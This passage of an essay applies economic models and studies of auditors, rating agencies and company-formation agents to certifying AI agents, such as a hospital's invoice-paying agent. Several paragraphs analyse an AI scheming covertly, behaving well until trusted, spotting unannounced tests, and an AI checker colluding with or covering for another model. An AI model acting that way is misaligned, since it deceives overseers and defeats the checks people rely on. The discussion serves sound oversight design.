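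Evidence that an AI agent failed can be hard, meaning that the hospital can verify it. A certifier can hand over the invoice that fooled the agent and a frozen copy of the agent, and the hospital can rerun the test. Evidence that an agent is safe is mostly soft. If the certifier reports that the agent handled 10,000 invoices without paying a fraudster, the hospital can't tell whether the invoices were unusually easy, or whether the developer supplied the same version that it sells. Machine-checked proofs are hard evidence, but only of the exact property proved.

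The agent's own account of its reasoning doesn't settle the matter either, because the reasoning a language model writes down may not be what produced its decision (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026, *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*). Kessler's result is therefore most useful for checking the developer's conduct, such as whether it ran a test it had promised. For flaws in the agent itself, someone will usually have to pay the price described in Tirole's model.

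Soft reports can be useful if the principal questions the supervisor and the agent separately, as Baliga proposes. If both admit the damaging fact, the supervisor collects the reward. If both deny it, the agent gets its full price. If they disagree, neither gets anything. Baliga shows that telling the truth is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither party gains by changing its answer alone, and that collusion does not upset it. The principal pays no more than it would with hard information.

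But this requires the agent to know whatever the supervisor knows, and to tell the truth when it gains nothing by doing so. In Baliga's scheme, if the supervisor reports the fact, the agent does no worse by denying it than by confessing. Angelucci and Russo instead assume that the supervisor may harm the agent even when she gains nothing from it, and may threaten a false report to extort money. In their model, her soft reports are useless if she arrives only after the agent has done its work.

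The gatekeeper becomes useful if the principal appoints her before the agent starts and rewards both of them when the project succeeds. She wants the agent to work hard, so she promises not to cheat it afterwards. For AI, this is an argument for bringing in the certifier while the developer is still building the agent, and for tying some of the certifier's pay to the agent's later performance. However, this depends on a visible measure of success, which the hospital lacks. It might get one by auditing a random sample of old payments in depth.

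### Why an agency inflates its ratings

A gatekeeper can also bias its opinion without any secret deal if its ordinary fee depends on what it concludes. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a rating agency in this position.

An issuer wants to sell an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. Good investments never default, and bad ones sometimes do. A rating agency announces its fee, examines the investment and receives a private, usually accurate signal of its quality. It then shows the issuer a proposed rating, and the issuer pays only if it publishes the rating. Since no issuer wants to publish a bad rating, the agency earns nothing from one.

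Reputation is the agency's reason to be honest. If the investment defaults, investors learn whether the agency had seen a bad signal and reported a good one. If it did, they ignore its ratings from then on, but they forgive honest mistakes. Real investors could seldom tell the two apart, as Bolton and colleagues acknowledge. An agency that has seen a bad signal will inflate the rating if

fee > chance of default after a bad signal × future profits lost

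Suppose the signal is right 90% of the time, bad investments default 20% of the time, and the agency's future profits are worth 100. The expected cost of lying is 0.9 × 0.2 × 100 = 18.

The agency can charge more for an inflated rating when more investors are trusting. Trusting investors take ratings at face value, while sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives and ignore a rating they expect to be inflated. In an invented example that satisfies the model's conditions, the issuer earns 110 by selling without a rating and 150 with a good rating that every investor believes. If 80% of investors are trusting, an inflated rating brings in 120, so the issuer will pay at most 10 for it. The agency stays honest because that is less than 18. If 90% are trusting, the rating brings in 135 and the issuer will pay up to 25, so the agency lies.

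Ratings should therefore be most inflated in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer investments fail. In the market for AI certificates, the equivalent of trusting investors would be hospital boards that read a narrow certificate as approval of the whole product. The more such boards there are, the more a developer will pay for a favourable certificate, and the stronger the certifier's reputation must be for it to refuse the money.

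### Why competition can make ratings worse

Adding a second agency can make it easier for a bad investment to be sold with a good rating, even though two opinions contain more information than one. The issuer can look at both ratings and publish only the better one, and trusting investors who see a single good rating do not ask what the other agency thought. If each agency is honest and right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, a bad investment has a 10% chance of getting a good rating from one agency, a 19% chance of getting at least one from two, and a 27% chance of getting at least one from three.

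Bolton and colleagues show that, when a substantial share of investors are trusting, a market with two honest rating agencies serves investors and issuers, taken together, less well than a market with one. Two honest agencies are still better than one that lies. Competition can keep agencies honest because each can charge only for what its rating adds to the other's. When a second rating adds little, the fee is too small to be worth lying for. But competition also reduces the future profits that an agency risks by lying. In a two-period version of the model, where the value of a reputation comes from later sales, the two effects cancel out and the single agency is always better.

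Bolton and colleagues also examine a 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the three main rating agencies, which made issuers pay up front, whatever the rating. In the model, this removes an agency's reason to inflate ratings, much as a fixed wage keeps Tirole's engineer honest when nobody can bribe her. Issuers could still hide bad ratings, so agencies would also have to disclose every rating that an issuer paid for. Even then, an agency that has already been paid has no reason to spend money on accuracy, and Bolton and colleagues suggest that regulators would have to oversee its methods. A certifier of AI agents paid in the same way would be harder to capture, but it might invest too little in accuracy to keep up with the agents it assesses.

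### How honest opinions become biased

Issuers have paid for ratings since the 1970s, yet inflated ratings became a serious problem only in the years before the 2008 crisis. Skreta and Veldkamp proposed that this happened because assets had become more complex. In their model, every agency gives an unbiased forecast, but the forecasts become less precise as assets become more complex, and the issuer chooses among them.

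Suppose an asset is worth 50, and each of two agencies is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate it by 1. The higher of the two estimates is 51 three times out of four and 49 otherwise, so it averages 50.5. If the asset is so complex that each agency is off by 10, the higher estimate averages 55. The upward bias is then ten times as large, even though both agencies report honestly and each is still right on average.

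AI agents are hard to evaluate, so honest evaluators are likely to disagree about them. A developer that consults several evaluators and publishes only the best result will have a flattering certificate even if it has captured none of them. Replacing the chosen evaluator's staff or cutting its ties to the developer would not fix this. The hospital would need to know how many evaluators the developer approached.

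Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, show that rating shopping matters even when investors are rational. Investors in their model do not know how many agencies the issuer consulted, so when they see one good rating, they cannot tell whether the issuer also received a bad one and withheld it. They allow for this in the price they pay, so they are not fooled on average, but some bad projects still get funded. If investors could see every contact between issuers and agencies, they would assume the worst about a missing rating, and issuers would have to publish all their ratings. The SEC proposed a disclosure rule of this kind in 2009 but did not adopt it.

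### When the agent is an AI system

All of these models were written about people and companies, and economists disagree about how much we can learn from them about AI. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that they are evidence against predictions that delegating to AI will end in catastrophe. Economists measure the losses from delegation partly by agency rents, the extra that an agent can extract because its principal cannot monitor it perfectly, and in most models these rents are modest.

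These models are weak evidence of safety. Most assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out the accidents that worry AI researchers, where a system does something harmful that nobody had thought of. A few economists have modelled principals who are unaware of some actions, but in those models the harm follows almost directly from assuming unawareness. Few models have a principal who reasons less well than the agent. Rents also do not measure what an agent later does with the resources it gains. The models do not show that catastrophe is likely either, but they could help estimate how much an AI agent might extract from a particular task.

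Rauba and colleagues are more optimistic about the theory. They consider systems in which one AI agent assigns subtasks to others and combines the results. The supervising agent can't see everything the others have read or interpret their internal computations. Rauba and colleagues argue that if the other agents' goals also differ from the supervising agent's, this is a principal-agent problem and designers should use economists' tools to address it.

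The same framework has also been applied to scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals of its own. If an agent secretly misbehaves on the job, the problem is what economists call moral hazard, or hidden action. If it behaves well only until people trust it, the problem is adverse selection, or hidden type. A hospital needs different checks for each. Testing before deployment is meant to reveal the agent's type, while a service that countersigns payments can stop a harmful one even if the tests revealed nothing.

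The remedies apply less well to AI agents. Rauba and colleagues illustrate them with a gold miner whose effort his employer can't see. A $100 bonus for a rich find raises the employer's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433, because the miner wants the money and works harder. They concede that it is unclear what a contract with an AI agent would be. They answer the objection that language models may not act rationally by saying that developers train them to optimise an objective. But an agent trained on an objective may not pursue it in use, which is why scheming is a problem.

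Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, leave incentives aside and ask when a principal should delegate at all. They prove that a principal should be willing to hand over every possible decision only if the agent shares every preference between actions that she would have after learning exactly what the agent believes and values. They describe this as near-perfect alignment, meaning that the agent's values must match the principal's almost exactly.

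Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. Suppose that for every $1 million of invoices, the hospital's clerks lose $10,000 through mistakes, while the agent loses $2,000 through mistakes and $3,000 by favouring suppliers who use the developer's payment service. The hospital saves $5,000 by letting the agent approve payments, but it should not let the same agent choose next year's payment service. A certifier can vouch for the agent's invoice approval by comparing the two error rates and measuring the bias, without having to establish that the agent's values are almost perfect, as vouching for it in every role would require.

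The theorem assumes that both parties have consistent beliefs and preferences and always maximise expected value. Herrmann and colleagues accept that this rarely holds, especially for neural networks, but expect delegation to be even harder to justify when the agent is opaque. Their expectation is plausible but does not follow from the theorem.

Several assumptions that are reasonable for the developer fail for its agent:

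| Assumption | The developer | The AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It responds to payments and penalties | Yes, up to the value of its assets | Only if its training has made it pursue something that others can give or withhold |
| Courts can enforce a contract with it | Yes | No; people control it through training, instructions and permissions |
| The principal knows what it might do | Roughly | Often not, since it may find a method that nobody considered |
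| It reasons no better than the principal | Usually, though it knows more about the product | Not reliably, and less so as agents improve |
| Secret deals with the supervisor are costly | Yes, because the parties must disguise favours | Unclear if the supervisor is also an AI system |

The last assumption matters most if the hospital uses one AI system to check another. Tirole's reward works because a bribe loses value when it is transferred and because the supervisor wants the money. Two copies of the same model might pursue the same outcome, in which case the checker would cover for the agent without a bribe. A larger reward would not prevent this, so the hospital would do better to choose a checker with a different developer and different training.

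## Experiments with auditors, advisers and company-formation agents

The models predict that a checker's report will depend on who chooses the checker, who pays it and whether anyone can verify the report afterwards. Researchers have tested this prediction by randomly changing those conditions for some real checkers. The most thorough trial involved factories in western India, mostly textile plants.

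### Changing who pays the pollution auditor

Gujarat is one of India's fastest-growing industrial states and has three of the country's five most polluted rivers. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures air and water pollutants and files a report with the state regulator. Under the written rules, a firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports.

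Hardly anyone believed the audit reports. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimates that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors probably weren't taking pollution measurements.

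Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 of the 473 plants subject to these audits in two regions and put them under new rules for two years. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks and at the same spot in the plant. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these repeat readings, called back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The other 240 plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

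Each visit has a 20% chance of being back-checked, so if an auditor invents the readings for 15 visits, the chance that at least one of them is back-checked is about 96%.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants under the old rules, where auditors did not expect it. For dust in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, and 73% as only just within it. The back-checks found 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Some auditors still cheated. Under the new rules, 39% of their dust readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

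Plants under the new rules then polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. Fewer than 10% of violations less than 50% over the limit led to a closure warning or loss of electricity, compared with over 70% of violations at more than ten times the limit. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. It falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped.

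Extra inspections by the regulator's own staff achieved less. In a parallel trial, the team sent recently retired officials to inspect plants, which roughly doubled inspections from two a year to four. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports preliminary results in which citations for violations rose but pollution did not fall significantly. The team attributes this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty.

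### The same auditors under two sets of rules

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Because the same firms audited both kinds of plant, neither a lack of skill, the arrival of better auditors, nor a general improvement in honesty among better-paid auditors can explain the difference. The firms had been able to report pollution truthfully all along, which makes this unusually clear evidence of capture.

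Duflo and colleagues also compare each firm's readings directly with the back-checks, but this evidence is less precise because few plants have both. In this comparison, the new rules removed about half of the under-reporting, but an effect of that size could arise by chance about one time in eight.

The experiment can't show which of the new rules mattered most, because it tested them only as a package. With 473 plants, it was too small to test them separately. Some of the rules would probably fail alone. An auditor who got more money but no back-checks could keep the money and go on inventing readings. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would win business even with back-checks. An auditor assigned at random but paid the old price could not afford to do the work.

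When accuracy pay began, at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to what auditors reported under the old rules. This evidence is indirect and weaker than the main result, because something else might have changed at the same time. Still, the Gujarat experiment does not prove that a central pool would work on its own, which is how some have proposed using it for AI auditors.

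Unlike Tirole's factory owner, the regulator could use back-checks as a later sign of quality and tie the auditors' pay to it. Back-checks were also fairly cheap. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the whole reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300. They warn that over a longer period the back-checkers might start colluding with the auditors.

### Companies for sale, no passport needed

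Company-formation agents set up companies for customers, including shell companies, which do no real business but can own property and hold bank accounts. Because criminals use shell companies to launder money and hide bribes, the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body founded by the G7 countries, require agents to establish who the real owner of a new company will be. This check is simpler than a pollution audit, which requires instruments and a laboratory, because the agent mostly needs to ask for a passport.

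In 2010 and 2011, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether company-formation agents asked customers for identification. Posing as 21 fictitious consultants, they sent more than 7,000 emails to nearly 3,800 agents around the world, requesting a confidential company and asking what documents they would need. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that 22% of the agents that replied asked for no identification. A customer would have had to approach about ten agents in the rich countries of the OECD to get an untraceable company, but more than 25 in tax havens. American agents seldom replied, but over 40% of those that did offered a company without asking for identification.

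The researchers also varied the emails at random. Some mentioned the FATF rule or the penalties for breaking it, and some offered to pay a premium for confidentiality. Others came from customers who should have worried the agent, such as a consultant in government procurement from a very corrupt country. Zimmerman, in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, gives the results for agents outside the United States:

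| Email | Offered a company without ID | Asked for uncertified ID | Asked for certified ID | Refused | No reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary customer | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Mentions the FATF rule | 9.0% | 16.4% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 48.6% |
| Mentions penalties | 7.6% | 19.3% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% |
| Offers a premium | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
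| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |

Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2015) report in *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law* that citing the rule had no significant effect. But Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) found in *Anonymous shell companies* that agents in tax havens did respond to mentions of international law, perhaps because their governments had been under pressure to enforce it.

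The premium reduced the share of agents who insisted on certified identification from 18.9% to 14.2%, which looks like capture. But it did not increase the share who asked for nothing, and slightly more agents refused or did not reply. Some agents may have been tempted by the money, and others may have taken the offer as a warning. The terrorism emails led to fewer offers of an untraceable company, but also to fewer demands for certified documents, mainly because more agents did not reply. A customer who gets no reply can write to another agent.

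Findley and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021, after governments had spent a decade tightening their rules. Offers without identification rose from 8.7% to 10% of approaches, and demands for certified identification fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The second list of agents was longer and somewhat different, so compliance may not really have fallen, but there is no sign that it improved.

The FATF reviews countries and grades them on each of its rules, but Allred and colleagues calculated that its grades on identifying companies' owners explained less than 4% of the variation in what company-formation agents did. A certifier who reads an AI developer's safety policies without watching what its staff do could be similarly misled.

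The three political scientists then approached banks, using real shell companies they had set up. In Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), *Banking bad?*, banks treated high-risk and low-risk customers almost alike. The companies' stated turnover, which ranged from $500,000 to $30 million, also made almost no difference. An earlier draft, *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), includes a survey of 116 scholars, who had predicted that banks would react much more strongly to risk. More than three-quarters of the emails to banks got no reply. Some banks may have stayed silent out of caution, but the researchers suspect that most of those that didn't reply never answer emails from foreign strangers.

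Findley and colleagues think banks follow routines that leave little room for judging individual customers. This doesn't fit either kind of failure very well. A bank that handles every application the same way isn't outmatched, because it could ask more questions, and if it were selling leniency, it would favour richer customers. A certifier could fall into the same habit by running its standard tests on every agent, whether the agent drafts newsletters or pays a hospital's suppliers. Paying the certifier from a central pool would not by itself change this.

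### Bias that the auditor does not notice

Checkers can also favour a client without being aware of it. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from one of the four biggest accounting firms five cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. The facts were the same for everyone, but half the auditors read that the company had hired them and half that they were working for an outside investor. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

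The difference is modest, and chance alone would produce one that large about 4% of the time. But the company was imaginary, and the auditors had no fee to lose. They also had good reason to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was headed "Auditor independence and bias".

A second experiment tested whether people know that they are slanting their judgements. Moore and colleagues recruited 112 paid volunteers to play buyers, sellers and their agents in the sale of a company, which eight professors of accounting and finance had valued at $14 million. Each agent gave a public valuation, then a private one to the experimenters, with a $3 bonus if the private one came within $3 million of the professors' figure. An agent who had knowingly exaggerated in public should have dropped the exaggeration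 to earn the bonus. But the private valuations were also biased, so Moore and colleagues conclude that the agents believed them.

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, a process they call moral seduction. This is a problem for the remedies in the formal models, which assume that a supervisor knows when she is hiding something. For example, a certifier who sincerely thinks that a payment to a changed bank account is minor will not claim a reward for reporting it as a serious flaw.

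The Gujarat experiment suggests that better incentives can overcome the influence of a close relationship with a client. But its auditors reported instrument readings, which leaves less room for self-deception than deciding whether an accounting method is acceptable. Much of an AI certifier's work, such as deciding whether a failed test makes an agent unsafe, is closer to the accounting cases.

### Telling the buyer about the conflict

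Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest include disclosure. In the hospital's case, the certificate would disclose that the developer had paid for it, and the board could take that into account.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested the effect of disclosing conflicts of interest. Volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer guessed too high. When volunteers learned of this, they generally discounted the advice too little. The advisers could exaggerate more after disclosing the conflict. They felt they had given fair warning and expected the volunteers to discount their advice.

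Disclosing a payment can leave a buyer worse off. Suppose an AI agent deserves a safety score of 70, and a certifier paid by the developer would normally give it 80. After disclosing the payment, the certifier gives it 90. The buyer's board knows it should be sceptical but not by how much, so it takes off five points and believes the score is 85. Without the disclosure, it would have accepted the 80, which is closer to the truth.

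Later experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found evidence for both of the advisers' motives, moral licence and strategic exaggeration. A buyer could protect itself by getting a second opinion, but people rarely seek one on advice that might be biased, because it takes time and money and may insult the first adviser.

In other experiments, disclosure helps, and there is evidence that feedback, sanctions and professional norms limit the damage. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the favourable results would hold outside the laboratory. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Moore and colleagues' studies of auditors and agents suggest that real advisers are often not lying on purpose.

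In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy give advisers a reputation to protect. They suggest that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. This is less reassuring for the hospital, because it may never learn that it got bad advice.

### Liability, reputation and competition in the laboratory

The 2011 study by Dulleck et al., cited earlier for its definitions of credence goods, mainly tests what protects uninformed buyers. Its 936 participants played sellers and customers. Each customer had a minor or a major problem but didn't know which. The seller knew, provided a cheap or an expensive treatment, and chose which of the two to charge for. The experimenters varied the protections customers had.

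In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, either liability or verifiability can be enough to keep sellers honest. In the experiment, liability ruled out undertreatment, while verifiability ruled out overcharging by showing customers which treatment they had received. Liability made a large difference, but verifiability had very little effect. A customer who can see which treatment they received still can't tell whether it was the right one. The model relies on sellers setting prices that make both treatments equally profitable, so they have no reason to choose the wrong one, but real people may not do that.

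Letting sellers build a reputation also had little effect. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient. This is a reason not to count on competing AI certifiers to discipline one another, though the experiment included only sellers and buyers, not certifiers.

The result supports those who want gatekeepers to face liability, but no court could prevent undertreatment as completely as the experimenters did.

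### Checkers who already knew how to check

In all these experiments, the checker or expert had enough skill for the task, or the task had no agreed answer. In Gujarat, auditors and back-checkers used the same equipment and methods. Dulleck et al. gave sellers a perfect diagnosis free. Moore and colleagues chose accounting cases without a clear solution, so their first experiment could show which side auditors favored, but not whether auditors would miss a well-hidden fraud.

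The company-formation experiments come closer to testing whether gatekeepers can be outmatched by their clients, but they don't test this directly. The researchers recorded whether a formation agent asked for the real owner's identification, not whether it could recognise a stand-in. A formation agent could therefore pass the test and still be easily fooled by a criminal who sends a stand-in's genuine passport.

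Plants in Gujarat also knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their filters or turn down the boiler that day. Unannounced back-checks worked well against this because plants didn't know when to prepare. An AI agent, however, may be able to recognise even an unannounced test from its contents, such as supplier names that look invented.

None of these studies set a checker against a much more skilled opponent. One practical reason is that researchers need to know the right answer to grade a checker. In Gujarat, they got it from back-checks by engineers who could measure pollution at least as well as the auditors. If the opponent can fool every available expert, a second measurement may only repeat the first mistake. Gujarat paid the bonus to auditors whose readings matched the back-check. Under the same scheme, a certifier who missed a hidden flaw in the hospital's agent would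 earn the full bonus if the back-checker missed it too, and a better certifier who found the flaw could lose money for disagreeing.

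## Statistical studies of credit ratings and audits

A back-check depends on the skill of the back-checker, but bond ratings can be tested against whether the borrower later repaid or defaulted. Researchers can make this comparison for thousands of ratings. Unlike the Gujarat team, they can't assign gatekeepers to clients at random, so they have to look for historical accidents that had a similar effect.

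Ratings run from AAA, the safest, down to D for default. A notch is one step on the scale, for example from A to A+. Bonds rated BBB− or better are called investment grade, and some pension funds and money market funds are allowed to hold only these.

### Who pays for the rating

Rating agencies used to charge investors, but this was hard to sustain because subscribers could pass ratings on to people who had not paid. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites the observation that agencies began charging borrowers at about the time cheap photocopying spread.

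Moody's began charging bond issuers instead of investors in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974, so for four years the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment models. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared their ratings before and after S&P's switch. S&P was the stricter of the two while investors still paid it, but after the switch its ratings rose to match Moody's. In their sample of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, the average rise was about 20% of a rating category. That lowered the interest rate borrowers had to offer by roughly 0.1 percentage points, a saving of $51,000 a year in 1974. The only bonds that benefited were those likely to bring S&P higher fees and those of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

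The higher ratings could be a sign of capture, but S&P may instead have raised them because it had learned good news, since a borrower that hires an agency may also show it figures that the public never sees. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) studied the switches at both agencies and found that issuer-paid ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to investor-paid ones. It also found that when issuer-paid agencies were more optimistic, the borrowers went on to earn higher profits.

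More recent data do not show that either payment model is better overall. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often and made fewer sudden downgrades of several notches, but it reversed its rating changes more often.

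All three studies can be right. Jiang and colleagues measured how high the ratings were, whereas Bonsall measured how much investors could learn from them. Charging the issuer may make an agency more likely to find a problem but less likely to report it. Suppose an investor-paid agency works from public accounts and always rates a bond either two notches too high or two too low. An issuer-paid agency sees the borrower's internal forecasts and is never wrong by more than half a notch, but it adds a fifth of a notch to please the client. Its ratings are biased but always closer to the truth. Qin and Zhou's results suggest that the agency matters as well as how it is paid, since S&P and Fitch are paid in the same way but fall on opposite sides of Egan-Jones.

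Default rates can help separate favours from better information. A client that gets a higher rating because the agency knows more about it should default no more often than other companies with the same rating. Baghai and Becker (2015), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, ran this test in India, where a 2010 rule made agencies disclose how much of their income from each issuer came from non-rating services such as consulting. An agency that sold an issuer such services rated it 0.3 notches higher, on average, than other agencies did, and the gap grew with the revenue. Companies that bought these services also defaulted more often than others with the same rating, so the better ratings were mostly favours. This result concerns fees for non-rating services, not the fee for the rating itself, so it does not refute Bonsall.

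An agency can also become more lenient without changing who pays it. Moody's became a separate listed company in October 2000, and its senior executives received stock and options. *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2012 draft) compares Moody's with S&P on 5,722 new bonds from 1995 to 1999 and 2,783 from 2001 to 2005. Moody's went from 0.30 notches stricter than S&P to 0.29 notches more lenient, while S&P's ratings showed no change. The shift was larger for big issuers. An AI certifier whose owners want fast growth could come under similar pressure, whoever pays its fees.

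Investors have conflicts of interest too. Mandel (2020), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, a think-tank defence of issuer-pays, points out that investors want cautious ratings when they buy, because a low rating makes the bond cheaper. Once they own the bond, they want the agency to be slow to downgrade it. A hospital that paid for its own certifier might likewise want it to be slow to withdraw the certificate once the agent was installed, since withdrawal would leave the hospital with an expensive problem. Charging investors also doesn't guarantee that an agency is honest with its regulator. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones in 2013 for material misstatements in a registration application.

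### Ratings of mortgage-era securities

In the years before 2008, agencies also rated large numbers of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which were newer and more complicated than company bonds. The issuer of a CDO buys a pool of loans or bonds, often linked to mortgages, and sells claims on the pool's income in layers called tranches. The top tranche, whose investors are paid first, usually had an AAA rating. Issuers wanted this tranche to be as large as possible because AAA debt is the cheapest to sell.

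Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and compared the AAA share that a leading agency's own model allowed with the share that the agency actually approved. In the 2009 draft of the study, Griffin and Tang report that 84% of the agency's adjustments were upward. On average, they added 12.1 percentage points of AAA debt to a deal. The deals that did worst in the model got the most help:

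| CDOs grouped by the AAA share the model allowed | Model's AAA share | Adjustment | Approved AAA share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest fifth | 42.6% | +26.8 points | 69.4% |
| Highest fifth | About 85% | About zero | 85.3% |

Griffin and Tang found that the agency's adjustments were not explained by features that might justify departing from its model, such as an unusually experienced CDO manager or insurance on the deal. Deals with larger upward adjustments also suffered more downgrades by July 2009, so the agency's judgement had made its ratings worse.

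The agency also applied its own default standards leniently. Among CDOs issued before April 2007, only 1.4% of AAA tranches met its standard for how rarely AAA debt should default, and most met only the standard for AA. Griffin and Tang estimate that without either kind of leniency, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average, and the 916 deals would have been worth about $86 billion less.

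The agency's own calculations supported lower ratings, so this is better evidence that the agency was captured than that it was outmatched, although the study did not observe fees or motives. The model may also have been wrong. Griffin and Tang mention that the market may have held unrealistic assumptions about house prices and about how many loans would default together. Paying the agency differently would not have corrected those assumptions.

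Rating agencies seem to have treated large issuers more leniently than small ones. A 2012 study by He, Qian and Strahan, which Baghai and Becker cite as indirect evidence of a conflict of interest, compared mortgage securities from the two groups. During the boom of 2004 to 2006, investors demanded higher yields from large issuers than from small ones on securities with similar ratings. Some investors evidently suspected that the agencies were favoring their best customers. The large issuers' securities later lost more of their value.

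*Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that AAA tranches of CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P were more likely to default than those rated by only one of them. Ratings shopping alone would suggest the opposite, because an issuer with two AAA ratings did not have to hide a bad opinion. The two agencies often disagreed considerably about the risks in a deal, yet they typically approved AAA tranches of identical size, which suggests that the stricter agency adjusted its result to match its rival's. Two ratings are useful only if one agency does not copy the other. Mandel cites a study of mortgage-backed securities with a contrary result for tranches below AAA, where those with a single rating had much larger losses.

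Mandel also defends the agencies' record by noting that, among mortgage securities and CDOs rated in 2006, those with higher ratings defaulted less over the next ten years. That is true, but it doesn't address the main complaint, because agencies can rank securities in the right order and still rate nearly all of them too high. The order may be enough for an investor choosing between two bonds, but a pension fund that can buy only investment-grade bonds needs to know whether a bond actually meets that standard. A hospital that relies on a pass-or-fail certificate has the same need.

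### What happens when another agency enters

Becker and Milbourn studied how Moody's and S&P responded to competition from Fitch, the third-largest agency, in ordinary corporate bonds. In the median industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn used these differences to measure the response.

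S&P's and Moody's ratings became more generous as Fitch's market share grew. A 14-percentage-point rise in Fitch's share was associated with a one-notch improvement for about one company in five, or one in nine after Becker and Milbourn controlled for lasting differences between companies and changes in their accounts. The ratings also became less informative. Companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

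Ratings shopping is an unlikely cause. Moody's and S&P rate almost every public corporate bond in the United States whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer can't suppress a bad rating. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits from a good reputation, one of the two effects in Bolton and colleagues' model.

Becker and Milbourn's result is disputed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) also used Fitch's market share but found no relation between it and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Fitch may have grown most in industries where ratings were rising for other reasons. Becker and Milbourn had tried to rule this out, partly by predicting Fitch's later growth from its position in 1995. Without a randomized experiment, it is hard to know which study handled the problem better.

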